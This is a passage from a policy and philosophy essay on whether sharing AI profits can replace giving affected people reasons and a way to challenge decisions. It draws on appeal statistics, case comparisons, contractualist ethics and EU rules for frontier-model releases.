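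A 5 per cent stake would also give the government few votes at OpenAI but a financial interest in the company's success. If the government had already owned part of OpenAI when it issued the June export order, Anthropic's customers could reasonably have asked whether the order was meant to protect the country or the government's investment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxes instead. Fortune (2026) reports that he would consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Taxes on "relevant companies" or on investment gains could pay for it. Anthropic has also promised $200 million for research on such policies. This research may help governments choose well, but it doesn't compensate people who have lost their jobs.

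According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the company would introduce help in stages, with investment accounts and wage insurance now, more generous unemployment insurance if job losses reach the level of a recession, and something like a basic income only if unemployment becomes worse than ever before. This avoids an expensive programme that may turn out to be unnecessary. But a translator who loses her work while most people still have jobs would not receive a basic income until the rest of the economy got much worse.

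With a tax, elected politicians set the share, and voters can remove them if they set it badly. Recipients would therefore have more control than under a Windfall Clause or through OpenAI's foundation. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper with the same title as the later report, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that taxes may be the better policy overall. But they argue that a few willing companies can start a Windfall Clause, whereas a new tax needs a political majority, and that a private contract can send money abroad more easily than most taxes can.

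That could matter to a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American AI model. She can't vote on American taxes and probably wouldn't receive an American dividend. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes a proposed fund, the Windfall Trust, in which everyone born on earth would own a share. If an AI company put enough money into it, she would receive a payment wherever she lived, but she would still have no way to challenge her employer's decision to replace her.

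## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A worker who receives a share of AI profits still can't challenge the decision that ended her job. In several of the other cases, people could bring a challenge, but few of them got any money. The table compares the six cases by reasons, standing, reviewer and remedy.

| Case | Reasons | Standing | Reviewer | Remedy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
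| Kidneys in the US, livers in the UK | Published formulas, though British patients struggled to get theirs explained | American patients could object to the rule; British doctors could appeal only over who joins the list | Mostly the bodies that wrote the formulas | A new rule and restored waiting time in the US | American planners dropped the benefit formula; Britain is preparing changes |
| South Africa's relief grant | A stock phrase for applicants, fuller reasons in court | Refused applicants, and organisations acting in the public interest | A tribunal for refusals, courts for the rules | Court orders against the rules, but no back pay | A higher income limit in 2022; the 2025 orders are on hold |
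| Uber's suspensions | Too few, the regulator found | Drivers, alone or through an organisation | Courts and the Dutch regulator | Reopened accounts, information and fines | Uber stopped the practices; its appeal against the latest fine continues |
| Meta's Board and Anthropic's public constitution | Published rulings and published principles | Meta's users; nobody at Anthropic | The Board; Anthropic itself | Binding orders on posts, advice on rules | Meta restored posts and amended rules; Claude 3 gained one public principle |
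| Access to Claude Mythos | General reasons for the limits, none for individual exclusions | Nobody | Anthropic and the US government | Later access | About 150 more organisations, then open applications |
| Shares of AI profits at OpenAI | Little that the public could demand | Two state attorneys general | The attorneys general | Conditions on the restructuring | The foundation kept control and received a 26 per cent stake |

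### Single results and the rules behind them

The four questions do not cover what a person can challenge. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes an earlier framework that starts with this question, and the answer made a large difference in these cases. Users won nearly all their appeals over the Colombian cartoon, but Meta's software kept deleting copies until the Board intervened. When the American kidney network corrected its rule on blood tests, thousands of patients got waiting time back without having to appeal.

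A rule applies to more people than a single result does, but challenges to rules are slow. American planners spent ten years on the kidney formula, and Uber's drivers waited six years for a decision on their suspensions. Britain's liver panel, by contrast, normally answers within five working days. Someone like Karim, who earns nothing from Uber while his account is closed, needs his own result corrected first.

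The South African grant fits the pattern worst. The 2023 lawsuit challenged almost every part of the system and succeeded, but the court's orders have had no effect while the government appeals. The few applicants who won their individual appeals became entitled to the money. Black Sash had done better in 2022 by suing over one number, the income limit, perhaps because it is easier for a government to concede one figure than to rebuild a whole system.

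### Who appeals, and who wins

Most people who could appeal against a refusal don't. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's Medicare coverage. Doctors must ask the insurer's permission before giving certain treatments, and insurers use AI to review some of these requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million requests that insurers refused in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed against only 11.5 per cent of those refusals, but insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the decisions they reconsidered.

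In 2025, the latest year with figures, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This doesn't show that appeals have become harder to win, because the 2024 figures covered all the insurers and urgent requests too. The insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received in 2025.

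By contrast, most of the South African applicants surveyed by Howson and colleagues had appealed, but very few had ever won. An American doctor can send the insurer records that were missing from the first request, whereas the South African applicants couldn't add anything. So a low success rate may mean that most refusals were right, or that the appeal process couldn't detect that they were wrong.

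A high success rate can mislead too. It is tempting to conclude from the 2024 figures that insurers get about 80 per cent of their refusals wrong. Suppose they refuse 1,000 requests:

appealed: 1,000 × 11.5% = 115

reversed: 115 × 80.7% ≈ 93

never appealed: 1,000 − 115 = 885

For simplicity, we can assume that all 93 reversals corrected mistakes and that the 22 refusals upheld on appeal were right. Nobody has checked the remaining 885, so the appeal figures are consistent with very different error rates. If those 885 contain no mistakes, the insurers were wrong in 93 cases out of 1,000, or about 9 per cent. If mistakes are as common among them as among the appealed cases, there are another 714, and the insurers were wrong about 81 per cent of the time.

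The people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Doctors may appeal only when they have a strong case, in which case the other refusals will contain fewer mistakes. But the sickest patients may have strong cases and no energy to pursue them. Checking a random sample of all refusals, whether or not anyone appealed, would show how common mistakes are.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked a random sample of 250 prior authorization requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. Specialists reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

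In the example, 13 per cent would be 130 mistakes. Appeals corrected 93 of them, which leaves 37 among the 885 people who never appealed, or about 4 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the two sets of figures come from different years, and an insurer may reverse a refusal because of new documents rather than because its first decision broke the rules. But 4 per cent of the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed in 2024 would be about 150,000 patients.

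### Groups and lone challengers

Organisations brought the South African case and the French drivers' complaint. They could pay for lawyers or experts and collect statements from dozens of people, so each story was harder to dismiss as an isolated mistake. Individuals seem to want this kind of help. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues studied decisions by public AI systems and found that people asked for cooperation in making sense of a decision, support in challenging it and clarity about who was responsible (*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, 2025).

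Transplants fit this pattern least well. Miriam Holman's lawsuit got the lung zones replaced within days. CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract also produced a ruling on explanations that applies throughout the EU.

Good organisation also achieved little for the European institutions that wanted access to Mythos. Finance ministers, central banks and the European Parliament are very well connected, but none had standing to demand an answer from Anthropic. Holman and CK had a right to be heard, which probably mattered more than the number of people complaining. A group's main advantage is that it has the resources to use such a right on behalf of people who couldn't use it alone.

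### Reviewers who can order a change

An explanation may help people decide what to argue, but they still need someone with the power to act on the argument. Sarah Meredith eventually worked out how her age affected her liver score, but nobody could change the score for her. The user whose cartoon Meta had deleted got it back because the Board could order Meta to restore it.

Abiri proposes that companies have an appeals unit separate from the people who made the decision, and that anyone who loses there should be able to go to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Without this, Abiri warns, people who appeal learn that the process is just for show.

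Medicare Advantage has something like the second stage. If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Private Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic step. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 47 per cent of appealed refusals in the Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in the marketplace plans, compared with 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage. KFF notes the inspector general's suggestion that insurers are more careful with an appeal when an outsider may review it next. That is plausible, but the three markets serve different patients, so other differences could also explain the gap.

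The American kidney formula fits the pattern worst, because no court or regulator made the planners abandon LYFT. The simulation and patients' objections persuaded them, though the government's objection later stopped the 20/80 proposal. Good evidence persuaded the planners partly because they and the patients both wanted to use scarce kidneys fairly, and because patients and their families held seats on the network's board. An insurer that saves money with every refusal may be harder to persuade.

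Power is also not enough if the person using it won't listen. In June, the US government used its power to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users, but the customers who lost access had no way to put their case to the officials responsible.

### Do people think an appeal makes a decision fairer?

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested whether people care about appeals for reasons other than correcting mistakes. In the study, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and whether they offered safeguards such as an explanation or an appeal to a human.

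People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered an appeal, 12.8 points more likely if it offered an explanation, and 6.8 points more likely if it was independently checked for bias. Involving a human in the original decision added about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent.

Job seekers valued an appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 30 per cent as when it was 10 per cent. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher rate. Wang and colleagues think people may value an appeal partly because it treats them with respect. They acknowledge that people may instead doubt whether an appeal would work at a company whose system makes so many errors. The experiment also made appeals look easy, with no forms to fill in and no weeks of waiting, and it measured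 which system people preferred, not how fair they thought it was.

About 8 per cent of participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to companies that use it. This should worry employers who treat a steady supply of applications as approval.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) measured fairness more directly. They told 267 people about Kim, an invented customer whose loan application a bank had rejected using an algorithm. Some participants read that Kim could not appeal, others that Kim could object and send new information for the same system to assess, and others that a new human reviewer would decide again using the old information. The researchers also varied whether Kim got an explanation and whether an employee checked uncertain cases the first time.

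Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations improved participants' ratings of the information Kim had received, while the employee's checks had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. Even with an appeal, participants didn't think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with new information and −0.65 with a new reviewer. Karim needs both a chance to send his photograph of the bridge and someone new to look at it, but each kind of appeal offered Kim only one of these.

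*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites earlier research in which people thought an appeal was less fair if the original decision-maker heard it. Yurrita and colleagues compared appeals to the original system with appeals to a new reviewer and found no significant difference in how fair the whole procedure seemed. But their experiment couldn't isolate the effect of a new reviewer, because only people appealing to the original system could add new information.

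*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media posts that a platform had removed. None of the appeals the researchers designed made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. People's attitudes may therefore depend on the kind of decision and on what they already think of the organisation. An appeal that merely seems fair is also not worth much, because a bank could improve its fairness ratings by offering an appeal that almost nobody wins.

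Vaccaro and colleagues found that some participants used their appeals to object to the goal of moderating posts or to automating moderation. A reviewer who can only restore or remove a post can't do much about such an objection.

### Objections that never reached the consultation

The same kind of objection can also get lost in public consultations. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analysed 22 documents about three American public-sector systems, including the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016, scores a family's risk when someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect.

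The county described community engagement as a priority and held six meetings about the project. Those it consulted included social workers, service providers, advocacy groups, charitable foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists participants from the families whom the tool would score.

Some families object that the tool treats poverty as a sign that parents may mistreat their children. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county recorded, considered or rejected this objection. At the meetings, officials discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families and explained that it used only data the county already had. An ethics review found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate predictive tool. That supports choosing an accurate tool over an inaccurate one, but it doesn't address the objection that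 the county shouldn't score families in this way at all.

Pandey and Saxena conclude that the process filtered out objections to the tool's basic premise before participation began. They blame the categories in procurement papers and review forms, not bad faith by officials. Those categories had already settled what kinds of comment officials could record. The evidence is indirect. Someone may have raised the objection at a meeting without an official writing it down, and the research with families that Pandey and Saxena cite appeared in 2019, three years after the launch. Still, a parent who searched the official record would have found no answer from the county to the objection.

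In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition were able to object to the whole system at council hearings in 2020, three years after the city had signed the contract without consulting the public. The council voted to extend the contract. A 2021 law required a hearing and a council vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology, but it let the police decide what counted as an emergency in which they could go ahead without the vote.

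Oakland, California, did better. Its council must approve any surveillance technology before the city acquires it, after considering advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind this partial success: the law established the power to refuse in advance, the commission was independent of the police, the agency had to make the case for the technology, and it had to report every year. With only two cities and a county to compare, it is impossible to tell which condition mattered most. The commission had trouble using its powers. Its nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested.

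## Whether a share of the benefits can replace a justification

Suppose Allegheny County had paid $500 a year to every family it scored. Many families would have welcomed the money, but a parent who thought the tool treated poverty as neglect would still have had no answer to her objection. Whether the payment could make up for that depends on what the county owed her.

The argument that it couldn't has four premises:

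1. Some decisions, such as scoring families or releasing a frontier model, give one party power over people who have no similar power in return.
2. Each of those people has a claim to a justification that she could accept.
3. A decision-maker can meet this claim only by letting people examine the reasons, object to them and get an answer.
4. A share of the benefits gives people money or goods, but no reasons and no way to object.

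So a share of the benefits can't replace a justification. Few would deny that a payment is different from a reason. The dispute is about whether people have a claim to a justification, and whether a decision-maker has to hear them to meet it.

### People as recipients or as authors

The political philosopher Rainer Forst defends the claim in "Two Pictures of Justice", an essay in *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification* (2014). In the more familiar picture, justice is about who gets what, and people are recipients. Philosophers often illustrate it with a mother dividing a cake. Forst objects that they argue about the size of the slices without asking who made the cake or who gets to divide it. In the picture he prefers, people are authors of the rules they live under, and the basic question is "not what you have but how you are treated".

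Forst imagines a benevolent Leviathan, an all-powerful ruler who hands out whatever people need. He accepts that this might be good for people in dire need, but says it has little to do with justice, because they remain passive recipients. They would have no say if the ruler halved their rations the following year.

Forst also cares why people are in need. Someone who loses her home in a flood and someone who loses hers through exploitation may need the same help, but the second has suffered an injustice, and whoever exploited her owes her more than charity. If an AI company gives money to workers it has displaced and calls this generosity, it avoids the question of whether it owed them the money.

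Forst concludes that everyone has a right to justification. Those who make a rule must offer reasons that hold for everyone subject to it, and may not assume that others share their reasons. For example, a company might say that the public should accept some risk from its models for the sake of progress, but object when a competitor's model puts its own business at similar risk. It would then be asking others to accept a reason it rejects itself.

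### Principles no one could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a test of whether a rule is acceptable to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes his view that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject". The test compares individual people's objections. A person should withdraw her objection if every alternative would burden someone else more. The test does not allow adding up many people's small objections to outweigh one person's large one.

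People can also object to the way a rule treats them, even if it leaves them no worse off. Suppose a lawn will survive as long as at least 90 per cent of people keep off it, and the authorities let only members of a privileged racial minority walk on it. Everyone else could reasonably reject this rule, even if the alternative is that nobody walks on the grass. The rule would still insult them if the authorities paid them $10 each.

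This supports the claim to a justification, but not the further claim that meeting it requires a hearing. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that followers of Scanlon consider the reasons that people in a certain position normally have, not those of actual people. A company's ethics adviser could therefore apply the test without consulting the people affected.

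Forst wants people's actual assent, through institutions in which they can demand reasons. The best argument for this is practical. South African officials thought they knew what a deposit in a poor person's account meant, but they needed someone like Mmasengwe Seitheiso to tell them that the money belonged to a friend's children. An adviser who works for the company may also too readily assume that the people it harms have weak objections. A hearing may add little when the burden is obvious and the adviser has nothing to gain.

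### From moral theory to AI

Several researchers have used these ideas to decide what values AI systems should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling want an AI system's principles to come from fair processes. They argue that it isn't enough for the system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither approach takes seriously the need to justify the system's actions to the people it affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that a set of rules for weighing people's claims still leaves open who should write them.

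Someone could accept all this and still think that benefits are what matter. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that the aim of a fair agreement is mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare. On this view, a large enough payment might give everyone what a fair agreement is supposed to give them.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should justify an AI system's standards to everyone with a stake in them, even if everyone benefits. In their example, most users might enjoy the copyrighted short stories a model can write, but a developer could still give the copyright holders a veto out of respect for their claims. But they are less strict than Forst about hearings. They would sometimes let developers rely on what people would agree to, because real negotiations are slow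 and expensive.

This work is mostly about how an AI system should behave. A decision to release the system affects many of the same people, including some who will never use it. If they are owed reasons for the system's behaviour, they seem to be owed reasons for its release too.

### A million small gains and a hundred large losses

Suppose a company plans to release a model that translates legal documents. It would save a million customers $50 each, but a hundred specialist translators would each lose $200,000 in future earnings. The simplest approach is to add everything up:

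1,000,000 × $50 − 100 × $200,000 = $50 million − $20 million = $30 million

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a general version of this rule, which some AI researchers take as a goal:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, U₁(x) is how good it is for the first person, and w₁ is that person's weight. If everyone has the same weight and a dollar is worth the same to everyone, the company should release the model, whether or not the translators get anything.

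A rule of full compensation requires more. The company could charge each customer $20 and give the resulting $20 million to the translators. Each customer would still be $30 better off, and the translators would have lost nothing overall.

Scanlon's test requires comparing individual complaints. A simple measure of a person's complaint about an option is the difference between what she gets under it and the most she could have got under another.

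| Option | Each customer | Each translator | Strongest individual complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without compensation | Gains $50 | Loses $200,000 | A translator's, $200,000 |
| Release with full compensation | Gains $30 | Loses nothing | A customer's, $20 |
| No release | Gains nothing | Loses nothing | A customer's, $50 |

Releasing the model with compensation produces the weakest complaint, so it is the option to choose. The payment is part of what makes the release acceptable to each person. A defender of distributing the benefits could fairly say that, at least when the losses are financial, the argument against it rests on a false choice between compensating people and giving them a justification.

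But the company still has to find out what people have lost and what else they object to, and it won't learn this by sending them a payment. Lena, one of the translators, is 35 and expected to work for another thirty years. If her loss is $600,000, the standard payment of $200,000 covers the average loss but leaves her $400,000 short. She may also care about the craft itself, or think the company trained its model on her translations without permission.

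Now suppose that the model does no harm to translators, but criminals use it to shut down hospital computers and a hundred patients die. If an economist values each life at $10 million, the loss is $1 billion, far more than the customers' gain of $50 million, so the total counts against releasing the model. With 21 million customers, however, the gain would be $1.05 billion and the total would favor release, even though the same hundred patients would die.

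The company can pay the patients' families for their own losses, but it can't compensate the patients who died, so full compensation is impossible. If it could treat those payments as settling the matter, it would be allowed to let people die as long as it paid their families.

Under Scanlon's test, a patient's objection to dying outweighs a customer's objection to losing $50, however many customers there are. That seems right, but refusing to add up people's objections causes a problem when they have the same amount at stake. If a release would save five patients and kill one, all six have the same objection to dying, so comparing them one at a time wouldn't by itself show why saving five is better. The test is most persuasive when someone on one side has much more to lose than anyone on the other.

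### Why people might prefer the money

A family that can't pay this month's rent may have little use for a hearing next spring. Suppose the company has only $5 million to spend on the translators. It could give them $50,000 each, or spend the whole sum on lawyers, experts and hearings. Most of them would probably take the money, and a philosopher who insisted on hearings for the sake of their dignity would be denying them $50,000 each to uphold her own principles.

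Forst's view allows for a payment here. He says people have the right to a justification even if they can't use it, and that getting them the means to use it is itself a matter of justice. This suggests first paying people enough to live on, then hearing them. The translators might also agree to drop their challenge for $50,000, but they can make that bargain only if they have a challenge to drop. Without one, the company could offer them $5,000 instead. If the fund is small and the need is urgent, though, it may be best to hand out the money quickly.

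Hearings also favour people who speak well and can take time off work. Clive Grawe, who spoke against LYFT in Dallas, was a traffic engineer who could argue capably in a room full of surgeons. An equal payment also reaches people who would never speak at a hearing.

Payments don't avoid this problem entirely, because someone has to decide how large they are and who qualifies, and articulate people can lobby over that too. Scanlon's test helps a little because the weight of an objection depends on the burden behind it, so reviewers should look for the heaviest burden even if nobody has complained about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that developers who want to know whether an AI system's output is harmful could ask the people it would harm most directly. But reviewers can still overlook people who stay silent, which is a good reason to pay someone to find and represent them.

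The people who benefit from a release may also be silent. If a rival will offer the same service in a year anyway, and the customers' savings build up evenly until then, each month of delay costs them about $4.2 million in total. A five-month delay would cost them more than the translators stood to lose. Few customers will attend a hearing when each has only $50 at stake, so the reviewers may hear only from the translators.

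Someone who compares individual losses can answer that no customer loses more than $50. This answer fails if the model would help doctors find treatments, because a patient who dies waiting has as strong a complaint as anyone. Reviewers therefore need a deadline and someone to speak for those who are waiting. *AI Has No Rights* (Hodel and Kotut, 2025) proposes that operators of AI systems obtain people's informed approval before a system affects them, which could take a long time. It also proposes a complaint mechanism for people who hadn't approved a system, even if it affected them only indirectly. When people would die because of a delay and a release is easy to reverse, it may be better to rely on complaints after the release.

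Finally, a fair hearing can still produce an unfair result. The translators might present their case to a patient, impartial panel that awards them nothing. Martha Nussbaum, whom Forst quotes, compares people who trust procedures to a cook who assures her guests that the pasta must be good because she has the best machine on the market. Nussbaum thinks we should look at how people actually live.

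Forst replies that a result is just only if people reach it under conditions that everyone can accept. His procedure requires more than a hearing, since people must have roughly equal power to demand reasons, and those who gain least must have something like a veto over the terms. This would make bad results less likely, but people who deliberate fairly still make mistakes. Nussbaum's objection is a good argument for setting a minimum payment that no panel can take away. In a later essay on justice and AI, Gabriel asks for both public justification and fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

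### Good reasons without authority

Even if the company compensates every translator in full, explains itself well and turns out to be right, the philosopher Seth Lazar would still ask what gave it the right to decide. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he sets three standards for power over other people. It must serve good ends, its holders must follow proper procedures that include ways for others to challenge them, and they must have the authority to use it. Lazar rejects the idea that people gain this authority simply by using power wisely.

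Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of who they are. One of them tells you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. Picking it up may be a good idea, but the constable can't show that he has any right to order you to. He concludes that the town has failed to give the constable that right, because people can't recognise an authority that was set up in secret.

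If authority is a separate requirement, people can object even if the decision didn't harm them. A translator who received good reasons and full compensation may have nothing left to complain about. Lazar thinks the wider community can still object, because its members have a collective right to determine who exercises power over them. The company can't settle that objection by paying a hundred translators.

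The translation company might reply that selling a translation tool isn't governing anyone. Lazar's standards are strictest for those who govern, meaning those who set and enforce an institution's rules. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, also accept that the law may already have given companies the powers they use, such as hiring and firing. Some people have always lost work to competition, so the company probably needs no new permission.

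Stone and Mittelstadt think that new kinds of power need new authorisation. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, which gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. A company that decides which banks can prepare for a new kind of cyberattack is also doing more than ordinary selling. The banks' customers never authorised it to make that choice, even if its reasons are excellent.

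A generous dividend might make the company popular, but Stone and Mittelstadt warn against treating public acceptance as proof of legitimacy. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until the public learned of their misconduct.

Even a company with proper authority may say that competition leaves it no choice. Azmanova (2018), in *Relational, structural and systemic forms of power*, argues that people can use Forst's right to justification against those who dominate others and the social structures that let them do so, but not against pressures that bind everyone. Her main example is competition for profit, which constrains owners and managers as well as workers. If the translators ask the company to wait six months, it may answer truthfully that a rival would release a similar model in the meantime.

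Competitive pressure seriously limits what people can achieve by challenging one company at a time. They would do better to appeal to a legislature or regulator that can bind all the competitors. Sharing the profits wouldn't remove the pressure, and might add to it by giving the public a financial interest in the company's earnings.

### A small chance of disaster for everyone

The examples so far have assumed that the company knows who will lose and how much. But most releases impose risks, and Scanlon's followers disagree about how to judge them. On the ex ante view, people's objections depend on their prospects before anything has happened. On the ex post view, they depend on the harm that someone will foreseeably suffer, even if nobody yet knows who.

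Endörfer compares the two views with an example about air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, over a lifetime, of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten will be hurt. Beforehand, each can object only to a tiny risk, and that objection is weaker than a traveller's objection to a ban on flying. Flying is therefore acceptable on the ex ante view. But one of the ten will be someone like Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm, and his objection is much stronger than any traveller's. On the ex post view, flying therefore seems impermissible, and driving might be too, on the same grounds.

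The ex ante view has trouble explaining what anyone owes Jeb after the accident. Endörfer argues that it supports only compensation discounted by how unlikely the injury was, and calls this the callousness objection. Suppose that fair compensation for an arm is $1 million. The discounted amount is:

$1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $1

Jeb would get a dollar, like everyone else under the flight paths. Paying ten million people $1 each costs $10 million, the same as paying the ten injured people $1 million each.

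A defender of the ex ante view could reply that everyone would rather have the insurance than the dollar. That is probably true, but the reply bases Jeb's claim on what people would have chosen beforehand rather than on the loss of his arm. Endörfer thinks the ex post view handles compensation better than the ex ante view does, and that it forbids less than its critics suppose.

Unlike falling debris, an AI disaster might harm everyone at once or no one. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a new model causes a disaster that kills all of the same ten million people. Each person's risk is the same as before, and the average number of victims is still ten. But debris will almost certainly hurt someone, whereas the disaster will almost certainly not happen. Endörfer says that the ex post view may let us discount a harm if it is unlikely that even one person will suffer it. The view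 could then be stricter about ten scattered injuries than about the possible death of ten million people, which seems the wrong way round.

Neither view gives direct weight to the number of deaths, because each compares people one at a time. A follower of Scanlon could answer that a disaster on this scale is worse for each person in it. A mother would lose her children as well as her own life, and nobody would be left to continue anything she cared about. This strengthens her objection, though probably not by a factor of ten million.

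Endörfer quotes the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who would permit air travel if airlines took due care and anyone they injured could claim compensation. If an AI disaster kills everyone, nobody is left to claim, so a company releasing a model has to justify the risk by the care it has taken and by what the release offers to each person who bears the risk. *Contractualism and risk imposition* discusses a principle that gives weight to the aims an action is consistent with. The paper doesn't settle what a company must do, but a developer that tests its model thoroughly can more plausibly say that it aims to harm nobody than one that skips the tests.

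Whether a person could reasonably reject the risk depends heavily on its size. Suppose that six more months of testing would cut each person's risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that the delay would cost each person $25. Valuing a life at $10 million again, the reduction in risk is worth:

(0.0001 − 0.00001) × $10 million = $900

Anyone could reasonably reject an immediate release that saved her $25 at this price. But if the tests cut the risk from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, the reduction would be worth only 9 cents, and she would have little reason to demand the delay.

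Nobody can measure the risk of a new frontier model precisely enough to be sure which of these cases applies, and a company that wants to release one is a poor judge of its own estimate. A share of the benefits could help to justify a small risk to people who would otherwise get nothing from the model, as it could for people who live under flight paths but never fly, but it doesn't give them a way to check whether the risk is small.

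### Letting people contest the terms of sharing

A company could share its gains and also let people challenge how it shares them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people can reach a fair agreement even when some can't benefit, for instance by agreeing to compensate someone for harm. Forst thinks people must first have the power to demand and challenge reasons, and should then use it to decide who gets what. He adds that nobody can hand out power itself, but people can share out the resources it depends on, such as money for advisers.

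In the translators' case, the company might put $20 million into a fund and pay each translator $50,000 at once, without asking any of them to give up the right to challenge it. Those payments would use $5 million, and the other $15 million would stay in the fund until an independent panel had heard the translators' claims. Lena could show the panel that her loss was three times the average. Another $1 million would pay for advisers and for someone to find translators who hadn't come forward. This would cost each customer one more dollar, leaving each with a gain of $29.

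The translators should also be able to challenge the size of the fund. Otherwise, they would only be competing with one another for a sum the company had chosen. The Windfall Clause has this weakness because the company fixes the rates when it signs.

This kind of mixed arrangement suits losses that money can largely repair. If a release might kill people, those at risk need to be able to challenge the release itself, including its timing and safeguards, before it happens.

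## How a frontier release could be opened to challenge

A new model could kill or badly hurt people who have never used it, but neither EU nor Californian law lets those people challenge its release in advance. Developers must already write down some of their reasons for thinking a release is safe enough, and regulators read part of what they write. A challenge procedure could start from these documents.

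### Who reads the reasons in Europe

In Europe, the fullest account of a release decision goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. It asks signatories to justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and to describe how they decided to go ahead, including whether anyone outside the company influenced them. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

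Those conditions give critics something to test. A developer might write that its case depends on filters that stop 99 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack. A researcher who got past the filters one time in five would have a strong argument for reopening the decision, if she knew what the company had written. But the public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office normally gets the full report by the release date. It can agree to wait up to 15 working days if it receives the company's reasons at once, so it may not see the supporting evidence until the model is already on sale.

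Affected people may have no part in this. The code lets a company choose among eight ways to gather information about a risk. One is to hold community consultations and do other research with the public, but others include web searches and literature reviews. Outside experts who test a model are better protected. The company must not retaliate against those who follow the code's rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 working days.

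The decision to release a model stays with the company. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk reports. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but the company's leaders can accept that risk and release the model. Anthropic acknowledges that ruling out some dangerous abilities has become harder and can require assessments that are more subjective than it would like. The case for letting other people question a release grows stronger as the release depends more on judgement.

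Article 89 of the AI Act lets downstream providers, companies that supply an AI system built on a general-purpose model, complain to the European Commission that the model's developer has broken the rules for such models. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to give their names, explain their reasons and, where possible, attach evidence. If Inês's bank in Porto had built such a system, it might qualify. If the developer had refused to give the bank the model, the bank could not have built the system and so would have no right to complain under Article 89.

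Even companies that qualify to complain may hesitate. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the developer can see the complaint file when it defends itself, so a small firm would be openly accusing a supplier it depends on. The Commission's complaint tool for the general public does not cover breaches of the model rules. Inês could use it to complain about some products that developers build on their own models, but not to argue that a developer had assessed a model's risks badly.

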